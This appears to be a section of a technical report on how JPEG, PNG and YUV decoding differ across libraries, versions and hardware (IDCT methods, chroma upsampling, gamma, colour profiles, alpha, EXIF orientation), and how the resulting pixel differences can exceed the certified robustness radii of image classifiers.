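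A 2014 revision of the manual, libjpeg-turbo's *Provide a more thorough description of the trade-offs between the various DCT/IDCT*, compares the ifast and islow methods. For files saved at quality 85 or below, on the usual scale up to 100, there should be little or no visible difference between the two. At quality 97, PSNR is generally 4 to 6 dB lower when decoding with ifast than with islow, and sometimes the gap is larger. Above 97, ifast often breaks down, and its output can be worse than if the file had been saved at a lower quality. ifast is about 5–15% faster than islow on ordinary PC processors.

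Those losses measure how far each decoded image is from the original photograph, so they also give a minimum distance between the two decoded images. Suppose islow reproduces a 224 × 224 color image at 45 dB and ifast at 40 dB. Their L2 distances from the original are 2.18 and 3.88, so by the triangle inequality the two outputs are at least 1.70 apart. Changing this one setting can therefore move the decoded image of a high-quality file outside a certified L2 radius of 1.5.

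The third method, float, uses the same shortcut as ifast but with floating-point arithmetic, which avoids the coarse rounding of the step sizes. libjpeg-turbo describes it as mostly a legacy feature, much slower than islow and not significantly more accurate. Its results can also vary between machines and, when the library runs without its special processor instructions, with the compiler and its settings. The two integer methods should give the same results everywhere, so islow is the natural choice for a team that wants the same pixels in verification and serving.

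libjpeg-turbo normally uses the islow DCT method by default. The manual used to call it the integer method, but by November 2020 libjpeg-turbo's *Merge branch 'master' into dev* had changed the wording to "accurate integer DCT method". An application using the library can choose another method.

Most Python programs reach these methods through an image library. In 2019, Li and colleagues reported that PIL, now maintained as Pillow, used islow. TensorFlow's default was ifast on some systems and islow on others, and OpenCV did not necessarily use libjpeg at all. Any of these defaults may have changed. Wang and colleagues note that in 2021 PyTorch's example code for training on ImageNet decoded images with Pillow, so it used whichever method Pillow did. PyTorch's companion library, torchvision, also has its own decoder, so two PyTorch programs may well decode differently. Anyone who relies on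 a certificate needs to check which method is used by the exact library versions that the verification and serving programs run.

### 1.402 or 1.403

Li and colleagues also found two versions of the color conversion. The one they list for PIL and libjpeg has the constants from the JFIF specification, and the one they list for OpenCV has slightly different ones:

| | PIL and libjpeg | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|
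| Red | Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128) | Y + 1.403 (Cr − 128) |
| Green | Y − 0.34414 (Cb − 128) − 0.71414 (Cr − 128) | Y − 0.344 (Cb − 128) − 0.714 (Cr − 128) |
| Blue | Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128) | Y + 1.773 (Cb − 128) |

The red constants differ by 0.001. Cr runs from 0 to 255, so Cr − 128 has magnitude at most 128, and the two red values differ by at most 0.001 × 128 = 0.128 before rounding. The same bound holds for blue, and for green it is about 0.036. After rounding to the nearest whole number, each color can differ by at most one level.

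The two formulas usually produce the same red value. With Y = 120 and Cr = 160, they give 164.864 and 164.896, which both round to 165. With Cr = 174, they give 184.492 and 184.538, so one library stores 184 and the other 185. Because Y is a whole number, only Cr determines whether the results round differently, and they do for 17 of its 256 possible values. If an image contained all Cr values equally often, about 7% of its red values would differ, giving an L2 distance of roughly 0.23 at 224 × 224. The L∞ distance would be 1/255, which equals the entire radius in benchmarks that certify at 1/255.

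These constants matter only if the image library converts the colors itself, because a program that has libjpeg return RGB values gets libjpeg's constants. A gap of several levels between two decoders must have another cause. Li and colleagues show a visible difference between PIL's and OpenCV's versions of one photograph, mainly in very bright and very dark pixels, but they do not measure how much of it comes from the constants.

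Much smaller changes to the constants can also alter an image. In 2014, the maintainers of the original libjpeg replaced five-decimal constants with nine-decimal ones in version 9a. They report in JPEG Club's *Does the JPEG Library 9-10 of IJG conform to the respective ITU/ISO* that this changed the image data and forced them to rebuild their test images. The page calls libjpeg-turbo a fake and describes the older constants as a failure to follow the standard. For the encoding formulas printed there, though, the change moves an unrounded value by only about 0.001 of a level, which can break a test for identical output but can't move a value by more than one level. JPEG Club also concedes that the constants in islow are the same in both libraries.

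### Decoders on graphics processors and other accelerators

Developers may train a network on images decoded by Pillow and then deploy it on a device that doesn't support Pillow. They then need another decoder, and the hardware may make an exact match impossible. Wang and colleagues compared OpenCV, Pillow, the video library FFmpeg and NVIDIA's DALI, a library that can decode and prepare images on graphics processors. They describe DALI's decoding as "moderately different" from that of the other three, and the networks they tested also scored differently on images it decoded.

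Wang and colleagues attribute decoder differences mainly to the inverse DCT, but they did not measure the steps separately. They also mention smaller implementation errors, but their text has the placeholder "ADD EXAMPLES" where the examples should be. They state that differences in decoding and resizing change pixel values by at most one level. Rounding within a single step could cause a one-level change, but one level is too low as a general limit because color conversion alone can turn one-level differences into three-level differences.

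Their study therefore doesn't show which step makes DALI's output different. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for DVPP, the image-processing unit on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. An accelerator may use its own inverse DCT, upsampling and rounding, so choosing islow in the training program does not guarantee the same pixels in deployment. The only safe way to check is to decode the same files with both programs and compare the tensors.

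### The same package can contain different decoders

The user who started the thread *OpenCV reads image differently based on installation (pip vs conda)* installed OpenCV with pip in one Python environment and with conda in another. In each environment, a script read one JPEG with OpenCV, rasterio and scikit-image and checked whether the red values were identical. The rasterio and scikit-image values matched in both environments, but the OpenCV values matched those from rasterio only in the conda environment.

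The pip version of OpenCV came with libjpeg-turbo and the conda version with libjpeg. The script only tested whether the pixels of one image were equal, so the result shows that they differed but not by how much. Another user in the thread suggested finding the cause with OpenCV's getBuildInformation function, which prints the name and version of the JPEG library an installation uses.

The user in the thread got different pixels from one JPEG file because the two decoders computed different values from the same coefficients. Two copies of the same decoder with the same settings would normally agree. One reply advised never to expect identical results from compressing and decompressing with a lossy format. That is true of a photograph before and after compression, but here the encoder had already discarded the detail before either decoder read the file.

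Teams often change decoders for speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (Iglovikov and Kosarevsky, 2026) timed 12 Python decoders on four types of processor. On large camera originals, the fastest was 9% faster than Pillow on average. On a mix of originals and copies from social media, three decoders were about 40% faster than Pillow. A team that switches its training program for speed may not notice that its verification program still uses Pillow, since every decoder in the benchmark returned an 8-bit RGB array of the same shape. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky recorded the libjpeg-turbo build as well as the package versions, which is sensible for anyone who publishes a certificate.

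### Files that only some decoders accept

JPEG decoders don't all have to read the same files. CCITT requires every DCT-based decoder to support the baseline form of JPEG, which has 8-bit values and stores the image in a single sequence of blocks. Support is optional for progressive files, which store a rough image first and refine it in later passes, and for files with 12-bit values. The standard also defines an abbreviated format that leaves out some or all of the tables, and a decoder can read such a file only if it already has the missing tables.

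Decoders also disagree on whether to accept damaged files. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested 12 decoders on 276 progressive images from WhatsApp, each with an empty marker where a Huffman table should be. Eleven decoders accepted all 276, and the twelfth, ajpegli, rejected them all. To compare speeds fairly, the researchers removed these files from the mixed test set, which reduced it from 1,944 images to 1,668 and left only 48 of the 324 WhatsApp images.

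Iglovikov and Kosarevsky also tried one valid JPEG with four color components instead of three. Of the twelve decoders, only OpenCV, Pillow and simplejpeg returned a three-channel RGB array. A program that works with Pillow may therefore fail or need extra conversion code if a developer switches to one of the other nine. They stress that two such checks can't rank decoders for reliability. The checks do show that decoders can handle an entire class of ordinary files from a popular app differently.

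A rejected file usually causes an error, which is easier to notice than a few changed pixels. But the mismatch is silent if the program catches the error and then skips the file or tries a second decoder. Skipping files can distort the measured accuracy, as losing most of the WhatsApp images would in a test set like this one. If the program uses a second decoder, δ has to be measured between the verification program's tensor and the fallback decoder's, even if the two programs agree on every other file.

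## How far do chroma upsampling and library version move the pixels?

Most JPEG files store their color components at reduced resolution, and decoders can enlarge them in several ways. At a sharp color edge, the choice of method can change a red value by about 35 levels, more than four times a radius of 8/255. The method often depends on the library's version and default settings, so a developer may never have chosen it.

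### What the file leaves out

A three-number code describes how much color information an encoder keeps. A 4:4:4 file has one Cb value and one Cr value for every pixel. In a 4:2:2 file, two pixels side by side share one value of each, and in a 4:2:0 file, the four pixels in each 2 × 2 square share one value of each. *Know Your Library* (Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, 2022), a study of how libjpeg versions differ, reports that 4:2:0 is the most common.

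Tao points out in *JPEG Chroma Upsampling* (2024) that 4:2:0 halves the number of values before any other compression. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 brightness values. At 4:2:0 it has 12,544 values each for Cb and Cr, and the decoder must upsample those 25,088 color values to 100,352.

Different images can produce the same stored colors. Suppose an encoder averages the Cr values of each pair of neighboring pixels. The rows 100, 100, 200, 200 and 75, 125, 175, 225 both become the two samples 100 and 200, although the first has a sharp edge and the second is a smooth ramp. No decoder can recover both rows from the same two samples, so a decoder's developer has to choose an upsampling rule that suits one kind of image better than the other.

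### Copying and interpolation at a color edge

The simplest rule copies each sample to every pixel it covers. This is known as "simple" upsampling in libjpeg and as a box filter in signal-processing texts. The samples 100 and 200 become 100, 100, 200, 200, which reproduces the sharp edge exactly.

The alternative, "fancy" upsampling, blends each sample with its nearest neighbor. In libjpeg-turbo's *jdsample.c*, the source file for this step, each new value is three quarters of the nearer sample plus one quarter of the farther one. At the edge, the two middle pixels become

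(3 × 100 + 200)/4 = 125
(3 × 200 + 100)/4 = 175

which is exactly right for the ramp. Both results are whole numbers, so rounding has no effect here. Where the result ends in a half, the code rounds up at one pixel and down at the next, so that rounding doesn't push the values upward on average. With samples of 100 and 102, for example, 100.5 becomes 101 and 101.5 also becomes 101. A decoder that used the same weights but always rounded halves up would store 102 for the second pixel, so even two "fancy" decoders can disagree by a level.

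Copying and interpolation therefore differ by 25 levels of Cr on each side of the edge. The color formula multiplies Cr by 1.402 when computing red, so red differs by 25 × 1.402 ≈ 35 levels. With a brightness (Y) of 120, the pixel just left of the edge has a red value of 81 with copying and 116 with interpolation. Green differs by about 18 levels in the opposite direction, and blue doesn't change because it depends only on Y and Cb.

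Weaker edges also matter. The red difference is about 0.35 times the gap between neighboring Cr samples, and the blue difference is about 0.44 times the gap in Cb. A gap of 23 in Cr or 19 in Cb is enough to exceed a radius of 8 levels, and a gap of 6 in Cr is enough to exceed a radius of 2 levels.

Small colored details in 4:2:0 files can differ more, because interpolation combines four samples, with weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. If one Cr sample is 200 and all its neighbors are 100, copying gives its four pixels a Cr of 200, while interpolation gives them 156. The red values then differ by about 62 levels. A bright red dot two pixels wide, such as a distant brake light, could be stored this way.

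The L2 distance grows with the length of the edge. The changes in red and green together move each affected pixel by about 0.154, and a vertical edge has two such pixels per row. An edge running the full height of a 224 × 224 image gives an L2 distance of 3.26, and a 48-pixel edge is enough to exceed a radius of 1.5.

Tao magnified three images 16 times to compare the two methods and found the difference hard to see at normal size on a modern screen. Interpolation looked smoother, while copying kept the most extreme color values, which interpolation pulls toward the middle. The correct method for the serving program is the one the verification program used, even for an image that the other method reproduces better.

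### DCT scaling from version 7 on

The Independent JPEG Group (IJG), which maintains the original libjpeg, replaced the library's interpolation method in June 2009. According to the change log (Independent JPEG Group, 2024), fancy upsampling works directly on the frequency coefficients from version 7, and the group removed the old method because it was not reversible.

In a 4:2:0 file, each 8 × 8 block of Cr or Cb coefficients covers 16 × 16 pixels. The older decoder turns the block into 8 × 8 samples and then enlarges those. From version 7 on, the decoder evaluates the cosine waves at 16 × 16 points instead, and treats the frequencies that the file doesn't contain as zero. For a single row, the calculation is

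s(x) = Σᵤ a(u) cos[(2x+1)uπ/32]

where x runs from 0 to 15, u runs from 0 to 7, and a(u) is the strength of each wave. With 16 in place of 32 and x running only to 7, the same formula gives the eight original samples.

The table shows the results of applying all three methods to the edge between 100 and 200, ignoring compression losses. For the DCT rows, all samples are 100 to the left of the edge and 200 to the right.

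| Method | Cr at the six pixels nearest the edge |
|---|---|
| Copying | 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200 |
| Interpolation | 100, 100, 125, 175, 200, 200 |
| DCT scaling, edge in the middle of a block | 92, 88, 122, 178, 212, 208 |
| DCT scaling, edge between two blocks | 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200 |

At an edge in the middle of a block, DCT scaling overshoots on both sides and leaves ripples farther out. The largest difference from interpolation is 12 levels of Cr, or about 17 levels of red. According to libjpeg-turbo's page on the technique, enlarging an image this way tends to preserve edges but adds this "ringing" around them.

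At the boundary between two blocks, the result is the same as copying, because the decoder processes each block separately and a block with a Cr of 100 throughout contains no information about the next one. Interpolation reads across the boundary, so the difference in red is again about 35 levels. Moving the same object a few pixels sideways before saving the file could therefore double the largest difference between the two decoders.

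The two projects disagree about which method is better. The libjpeg-turbo README (2024) reports that, in the project's own tests, libjpeg 8 was less accurate than version 6b on images with subsampled color, and attributes this to DCT scaling. libjpeg-turbo has kept the 6b method.

### Fourteen versions compared

Beneš and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these versions. They work on image forensics and on detecting messages hidden in images, where a change of one level can matter. They tested 13 IJG releases, from 6b (1998) to 9e (2022), and libjpeg-turbo 2.1.0.

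They took 1,000 color images of 256 × 256 pixels from one dataset and 1,000 grayscale images of 512 × 512 from another, none of them previously compressed. They compressed each image with one fixed library version, decompressed the file with all 14 versions, and counted two outputs as different if any pixel value differed. The default settings were quality 75, 4:2:0 subsampling, fancy upsampling and the islow inverse DCT. The pattern was the same whether the fixed compressor was version 6b, 7 or 9e.

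For color images at these settings, the 14 versions produced three different outputs:

- 6b and libjpeg-turbo
- versions 7 to 9
- versions 9a to 9e

For grayscale images, all 14 agreed.

Further tests suggest that upsampling causes the split between 6b and version 7. When Beneš and colleagues turned subsampling off or switched to simple upsampling, 6b, libjpeg-turbo and versions 7 to 9 all produced the same pixels. The split at 9a remained, so it must have another cause, probably the more precise color conversion that IJG introduced in that release.

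Other settings produced more distinct outputs. The ifast inverse DCT gave four, and float gave six, the most in the study. Grayscale results also split, into two groups with ifast and three with float. On 4:4:0 files, in which each pixel shares its color with the one above or below it, libjpeg-turbo no longer matched 6b, because it interpolates the color and 6b does not. Such files are uncommon, but rotating a 4:2:2 file without recompressing it can create one.

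The same three groups appeared at every quality setting from 50 to 100. Beneš and colleagues also found no new mismatches when they tried image sizes that are not multiples of 8, which leave incomplete blocks at the border, or images with large areas of pure black or white.

The researchers then ran libjpeg-turbo on an AMD Ryzen 7 and an Apple M1, which use different instructions for fast image processing. The outputs were identical, and the researchers had checked from the running times that both chips were using the fast code. This suggests that a team can verify on a server and serve on an Arm device without changing the pixels, provided both run the same version with the same settings, but the test covered only one version and two chips.

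Library versions can also compress the same image differently. Versions 6b and 7 wrote different files in 995 of 1,000 cases, although typically only about 0.1% of the coefficients differed. This could affect a service that recompresses uploaded photographs before classifying them, but not two programs that read the same file.

### From PSNR to L2 distance

For each pair of outputs, Beneš and colleagues report the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of PSNR over the color images. All the images are the same size, and a lower PSNR always means a larger distance, so each PSNR percentile converts directly to a distance percentile, with the 5th becoming the 95th.

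The conversion depends on whether each PSNR covers all three color channels together, which the paper doesn't state. Between versions 7–9 and 9a–9e, the 95th percentile is 101.07 dB. A 256 × 256 color image has that PSNR when just one of its 196,608 values changes by one level, so the calculation must include all three channels.

| Outputs compared | Images that differ, of 1,000 | PSNR in dB (5th percentile, median, 95th percentile) | Median L2 distance | L2 distance at 5th-percentile PSNR |
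|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6b/turbo and 7–9 | 990 | 39.61, 49.00, 59.45 | 1.57 | 4.64 |
| 7–9 and 9a–9e | 267 | 81.29, 90.28, 101.07 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| islow and ifast, both in 9e | 998 | 45.38, 46.13, 50.07 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| islow and float, both in 9e | 997 | 52.88, 55.06, 59.58 | 0.78 | 1.01 |

The change at 9a is negligible for L2 certificates. Among the images it affected, the median change was equivalent to 12 color values moving by one level each. But it could still use up an entire L∞ radius of 1/255.

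The change at version 7 is about a hundred times larger. It also varies much more between images than the change from switching the inverse DCT. Switching from islow to ifast moves most images by an L2 distance of 1.4 to 2.4, while switching from 6b to version 7 moves some by less than 0.5 and others by more than 4.6. This makes sense if the upsampling difference depends on how much sharp color detail an image has. A test on a few photographs with muted colors could easily miss the difference.

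Recent papers certify ImageNet classifiers at L2 radii such as 1.5, the radius in the 2026 study of hybrid convolutions. The median distance here is 1.57, so more than half of these test images would fall outside that radius if one program used libjpeg 6b or libjpeg-turbo and the other used libjpeg 7. At the smaller input size of 224 × 224, the same average error per value gives a median of 1.38. A certificate with a radius of 1.5 would still hold for the median image, but with a remaining radius of only 0.12. For the worst 5% of images, the distance would be at least 4.06.

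CIFAR-10 images are smaller, and papers that use them also use smaller radii. At 32 × 32, the same PSNR figures correspond to an L2 distance of 0.20 at the median and 0.58 at the 5th percentile. *LipNeXt* compares networks at radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so the median image would be outside the smallest region and inside the other two. The real distances would probably be larger, because shrinking a photograph to 32 × 32 before saving it as a JPEG packs its color edges into fewer pixels.

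PSNR gives only a lower limit on the L∞ distance. At 39.61 dB, the root-mean-square difference over all color values is 2.67 levels, so at least one value must differ by 3 or more, and a certificate with a radius of 2/255 can't cover the image. Beneš and colleagues don't report the largest difference in any image, but the edge example suggests that a radius of 8/255 would often be too small as well, because a single sharp color edge is enough to exceed it. They also don't report a PSNR on real photographs for switching one version from fancy to simple upsampling.

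### How downsizing shrinks the difference

These distances apply to the decoded image at its original size. Most preparation code then resizes the image, which usually brings the two tensors closer together if both programs resize it the same way.

If the resizing step averages each group of k × k pixels into one, the 35-level difference in red shrinks to 35/k at a vertical edge between two groups, because only one of the k pixels in each row of a group differs between copying and interpolation. Halving the size leaves a difference of 17.5 levels, more than twice a radius of 8/255. The difference falls below 8 levels only when k is at least 5. If the edge runs through the middle of a group, the difference disappears, because 125 and 175 have the same average as 100 and 200.

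The L2 distance falls too. For an edge running the full height of the final 224 × 224 image, it is about 3.26/k, or 1.63 after halving and 0.27 after a twelvefold reduction. A photograph straight from a modern camera may shrink twelvefold before it reaches the network. A small web image or a cropped traffic sign may hardly shrink, so it keeps most of the difference. The distances in the table therefore can't be applied directly to a system that receives large photographs.

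### Versions and defaults in 2026

libjpeg-turbo is now the usual choice. In the change log for libjpeg-turbo's *3.1.90 (3.2 beta1)*, the project states that most operating systems use it. Version 3.2.0 was available by early July 2026, when Belka (2026), in *[PATCH] libjpeg*, proposed it for the firewall system IPFire. The application toolkit Qt includes the same version, according to Qt's *LibJPEG-turbo, version 3.2.0*. The browsers Chromium and Firefox carry the library as well, and Firefox's copy, which the code viewer Searchfox displays, has the same 3:1 blend.

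libjpeg-turbo uses fancy upsampling unless a program turns it off. Some newer decoders follow it closely. Tao reports that the decoder in the Wuffs library matches libjpeg-turbo's output exactly by default. A Rust decoder mainly uses the same triangle filter, as zune_jpeg's *upsampler.rs* (2023) explains, but sharing a filter doesn't guarantee the same rounding.

The Independent JPEG Group (IJG) still develops its own JPEG library and published release 10 in January 2026. The change log in *Reference Sources* lists no change to chroma upsampling, so the library presumably still differs from libjpeg-turbo in this respect. In *Update JPEG Image Decoding Software to 10*, Dyakov requests that Java's developers adopt the release. A Java service that used it would upsample color differently from a Python program built on libjpeg-turbo.

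A developer can build libjpeg-turbo to run programs written for libjpeg 7 or 8 unchanged, but the library still uses the 6b algorithms, according to its README. A program that appears to depend on libjpeg 8 may produce 6b pixels on one computer and real version 8 pixels on another. Beneš and colleagues found in 2022 that the Python packages PIL and matplotlib used different libjpeg versions on different systems, so the package version isn't enough to determine how it upsamples.

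The defaults differ more sharply on GPUs. The manual for NVIDIA's DALI 1.35 lists an option that makes GPU decoding use the same chroma upsampling as CPU decoding, but it is off by default. *nvJPEG*, the manual for NVIDIA's GPU decoding library, likewise lists interpolation as an optional flag that is off by default. This may explain some of the "moderately different" output that Wang and colleagues saw from DALI in 2021, although they didn't test upsampling separately. A team that verifies a model with DALI on a CPU and serves it with the same version of DALI on a GPU could therefore see differences of 35 levels at color edges.

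## What do PNG files, color profiles and other metadata change?

PNG compression is lossless, so every correct decoder recovers the same stored numbers from a PNG file. Programs can still turn those numbers into different pixels. PNG and JPEG files may contain a gamma value, a color profile or an orientation tag, which some programs apply and others ignore. The resulting differences are often larger than those between JPEG decoders. For example, applying a gamma value can change a mid-gray pixel by 17 levels, about twice a perturbation radius of 8/255.

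### Where PNG's guarantee ends

*Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, by Adler, Boutell and colleagues (2025), is the current web standard for the format. An encoder filters each row of pixels and compresses the result. Both steps are exactly reversible, and decoding requires no cosine transform or chroma upsampling.

The PNG standard doesn't specify how a decoder should deliver the image to an application. A PNG file consists of labeled blocks called chunks. Every decoder must handle the chunks for the header, the palette and the compressed pixels, but it may ignore all the others, including those for color, transparency and orientation. Two decoders can therefore conform to the standard and return different arrays from the same file.

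A PNG file can describe its colors in four ways, listed here from highest priority to lowest:

- cICP, four one-byte codes that identify a standard color space and value range
- iCCP, a complete color profile
- sRGB, a marker for the standard color space of the web
- gAMA and cHRM, a gamma value and the exact colors of the red, green and blue primaries

A decoder that supports color management should use the highest-priority description it understands, so an older decoder that doesn't recognize cICP may use the iCCP profile instead. Adler and colleagues note that programs without color management typically ignore all four descriptions.

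### How gamma moves a gray pixel

Stored color values are not proportional to light. Encoders usually apply a power curve, which leaves more of the 256 levels for dark tones, and the gamma value describes that curve. Suppose a file has a mid-gray pixel of 128, encoded for a gamma of 1.8, and a program re-encodes it for the more common 2.2. The program first computes the light intensity and then applies the new curve:

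(128/255)^1.8 ≈ 0.289
0.289^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.569
0.569 × 255 ≈ 145

A program that ignores the gamma value returns 128. Black and white don't change, but every value from 12 to 203 shifts by more than 8 levels, and the largest shift is about 19. On a uniform mid-gray image of 224 × 224 pixels, the L2 distance is 25.9, compared with a typical certified radius of 1.5. Downsizing doesn't reduce this difference much because neighboring pixels all shift in the same direction, whereas it does shrink the differences from chroma upsampling, which are confined to edges.

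Two decoders can also disagree when both apply the color information. Adler and colleagues recommend that an encoder that writes an sRGB chunk also write a gamma value of 1/2.2, for decoders that don't use the chunk. But the sRGB curve only approximates a 2.2 power curve, and it is straight near black. If the output is meant to be sRGB, a decoder that uses the sRGB chunk leaves a dark value of 16 unchanged, while one that relies on the gamma value converts it to 7. That difference of 9 levels exceeds a radius of 8/255.

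Some software has applied gamma incorrectly. An older Microsoft browser departed from the PNG standard by converting gamma for a display value of about 1.9 instead of 2.2, according to Microsoft's *2.1.2 [PNG:2003] Section 4.6, Additional information*. In an ordinary file with a gamma of 1/2.2, this error changes a pixel of 128 to about 115, when it should stay at 128.

Gamma also gives an attacker an easy way to exploit a mismatch. Suppose the verification program ignores gAMA and the serving program applies it. The attacker takes a PNG with no color chunks and adds one 16-byte gAMA chunk with a gamma of 1. The verification program's tensor does not change, so the attacker has used none of the allowed perturbation, but the serving program changes a pixel value of 128 to 186.

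### What a color profile does

A color profile defines the red, green and blue that an RGB value such as (200, 100, 100) refers to. Without that definition, the value doesn't specify a physical color. Profiles usually follow the International Color Consortium (ICC) format, and software uses them in pairs. The first profile converts the stored numbers to a device-independent color description, and the second converts that description to the numbers for the target color space.

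Adobe RGB covers more saturated colors than sRGB. By the standard formulas, (200, 100, 100) in Adobe RGB is the same color as (227, 100, 100) in sRGB. For this color, a program that converts the file to sRGB returns a red value 27 levels higher than one that ignores the profile. Mid-gray changes by only one level. According to *Improved image display by identifying the RGB family color space* (2024), most professional digital cameras use Adobe RGB, while sRGB is the default on the web.

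OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* shows that the library can return an ICC profile or cICP data as separate metadata, but none of its reading flags turns on color conversion. The operating system may still convert the colors, for example on a Mac when a developer has built OpenCV to use Apple's image readers. OpenCV's *Image file reading and writing* warns that these readers give different pixel values because macOS has built-in color management. The same line of Python can therefore return different colors on two computers.

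Pillow applies color profiles only when a program calls its ImageCms module. Browsers treat an image with no profile as sRGB, but may convert one that has a profile before a script can read its pixels. A developer can test whether TensorFlow, torchvision or a phone's decoder converts to sRGB by loading an Adobe RGB image filled with (200, 100, 100). The red value will be near 227 if the decoder converts the image and still 200 if it doesn't.

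### Bit depth and palettes

PNG files can store 16 bits per value, which gives 65,536 steps instead of 256. Adler and colleagues describe two ways of reducing these to 8 bits. The more accurate one scales and rounds:

output = floor(input × 255/65535 + 0.5)

A 16-bit PNG sample can be converted to 8 bits by rescaling and rounding it or, faster, by keeping only the upper 8 bits. A stored value of 4,351 becomes 17 by the first method and 16 by the second. The methods disagree on about a quarter of all 16-bit values, always by one level, which equals an entire L∞ radius of 1/255. If the values in a 224 × 224 RGB image were spread evenly over the range, the L2 distance between the two results would be about 0.76, or half of an L2 radius of 1.5.

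OpenCV converts 16-bit PNG files to 8 bits unless the program requests the full depth. Torchvision has kept the full depth since version 0.21, according to PyTorch's *torchvision.io.decode png*, and returns whole numbers up to 65,535. If later code divides these by the usual 255, white becomes 257 instead of 1. PyTorch recommends a conversion function that scales the values correctly.

An indexed PNG contains a palette of up to 256 colors and stores only a palette position for each pixel. A program that doesn't look up the colors in the palette gets the positions instead. The result has one channel, which would normally cause a shape error in a network that takes three. However, many programs copy a single channel three times so that they can accept grayscale images, and in those programs the mismatch causes no error. The positions may be unrelated to brightness, because an encoder can put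 the palette in any order.

### Transparency

A PNG can have a fourth channel, alpha, for the opacity of each pixel. A network that takes three channels has no use for it, so the preparation code must either drop alpha or blend the image onto a background. The standard formula for blending is

output = alpha × foreground + (1 − alpha) × background

Adler and colleagues specify that programs should apply alpha to light intensities, not stored values. They concede that using stored values doesn't harm image quality too badly, but the difference is large for a certificate. The table shows the results for a black pixel with an alpha of 128, or about half opacity.

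| Treatment of the pixel | Resulting value |
|---|---|
| Drop alpha | 0 |
| Blend onto black | 0 |
| Blend onto white, using stored values | 127 |
| Blend onto white, using light intensities (gamma 2.2) | 186 |

Two programs that both blend onto white can differ by 59 levels. Programs can also use different backgrounds. A PNG file may include a suggested background color, but viewers with their own background, such as browsers, should ignore it. When nothing else is known, the standard's suggested background is a medium gray of 153.

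OpenCV's image-loading function drops the alpha channel by default. A four-channel RGBA image loads as RGB, according to *Loads an image from a file*, the documentation for a MATLAB version of the function. Torchvision's general image reader leaves the channels unchanged by default (PyTorch, *torchvision.io.decode image*), so a transparent PNG keeps all four and usually causes a shape error.

Dropping alpha also exposes the normally hidden colors of fully transparent pixels. These colors can depend on the software that saved the file. In WebP, another image format with transparency, the ordinary lossless mode may change or discard them to save space, according to OpenCV. Two files of the same logo on a transparent background might therefore look identical but produce very different tensors.

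A PNG can also declare one color transparent instead of storing a full alpha channel. In a 16-bit file, the decoder must look for that color before it reduces the image to 8 bits. Otherwise, slightly different colors may become identical to the transparent one and turn transparent too.

### Adobe markers and CMYK in JPEG files

Most color JPEG files store YCbCr, but some store RGB directly. Adobe's software adds a marker with a code for the color transform, and a code of 0 in a three-component file means RGB. Suppose such a file has a pixel with red 120, green 110 and blue 160. A decoder that ignores the marker and assumes YCbCr treats these numbers as Y, Cb and Cr and returns an RGB value of (165, 103, 88), where blue is wrong by 72 levels.

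Files made for printing often have four components, for cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK). Adobe Photoshop stores the ink values inverted, so that 255 means no ink. A decoder that doesn't account for this turns white areas black.

Decoders also convert ink to RGB differently. A common shortcut computes red as 255 × (1 − C) × (1 − K), where C and K are the amounts of cyan and black ink from 0 to 1, and computes green and blue the same way from magenta and yellow. It converts pure cyan ink to (0, 255, 255), while a color profile for a typical American printing press gives roughly (0, 174, 239) because real ink doesn't reflect all green and blue light. The three decoders that returned an RGB array from Iglovikov and Kosarevsky's four-component JPEG may therefore still produce different colors.

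### The orientation tag

A phone held upright often saves a photo's pixels sideways and adds an orientation tag to the file's EXIF data, the metadata that cameras write. A program that applies the tag rotates or flips the pixels, while one that ignores it returns the sideways image. After both programs resize and crop to 224 × 224, the two tensors have the same shape.

Rotating an image, like swapping its channels, only moves values around, so δ depends on how much the image differs from its rotated version. If white sky ends up where dark ground should be, δ is close to 255 levels.

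EXIF tags are easy to overlook. In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) mentions a correction that made the study's image-loading code account for EXIF data. OpenCV applies the EXIF orientation tag by default, while torchvision applies it only on request.

OpenCV's IMREAD_UNCHANGED flag keeps the alpha channel but also turns off automatic rotation. A developer who adds it to preserve transparency in PNG files could load phone photographs sideways without noticing.

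Even within one library, image readers can treat the orientation tag differently. In MMCV, an open-source computer vision toolkit, the OpenCV and Pillow readers rotate images by default to match the tag, but the TurboJPEG reader always ignores it. Switching to TurboJPEG for speed would therefore leave some photographs sideways.

Qiu and colleagues list incorrect image orientation among the common errors in phone apps, because training images are normally upright but a device can capture images at any angle. Many of the popular classifiers they tested did worse on images rotated by 90 degrees.

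### Camera frames in YUV

A phone app or vehicle may get frames directly from a camera or video decoder instead of reading image files. These frames are often in YUV, which separates brightness from color much as YCbCr does. The common NV12 format subsamples color as a 4:2:0 JPEG does, so a frame takes 12 bits per pixel instead of the 24 for RGB. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of differences between training and deployment systems, reports that many hardware decoders use NV12 because it takes less space, including the one in Huawei's Ascend 310 chip. In its tests, converting images to YUV and back lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by 0.05 to 1.21 percentage points.

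The serving program has to upsample the color values and convert them to RGB, and two standards give different formulas. BT.601 dates from standard-definition television and has the same color constants as JPEG. BT.709 is for high definition:

R = Y + 1.5748 (Cr − 128)
G = Y − 0.1873 (Cb − 128) − 0.4681 (Cr − 128)
B = Y + 1.8556 (Cb − 128)

| Y, Cb, Cr | RGB with BT.601 | RGB with BT.709 | Largest difference |
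|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 128, 128 | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120, 120 | 0 |
| 120, 110, 160 | 165, 103, 88 | 170, 108, 87 | 5 |
| 120, 110, 200 | 221, 75, 88 | 233, 90, 87 | 15 |

Gray pixels are the same under either formula. For a strong red, such as the one in the last row, the wrong formula changes the green value by 15 levels and the red value by 12. A red traffic sign could therefore put an image outside a certified region of radius 8/255, even though the road around the sign hardly changes.

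The value range can differ too. Full-range YUV uses all the values from 0 to 255 for brightness, as JPEG does. Limited-range YUV, which is common in video, stores black as 16 and white as 235. To convert a limited-range brightness value to full range, a program computes

Y_full = (Y − 16) × 255/219

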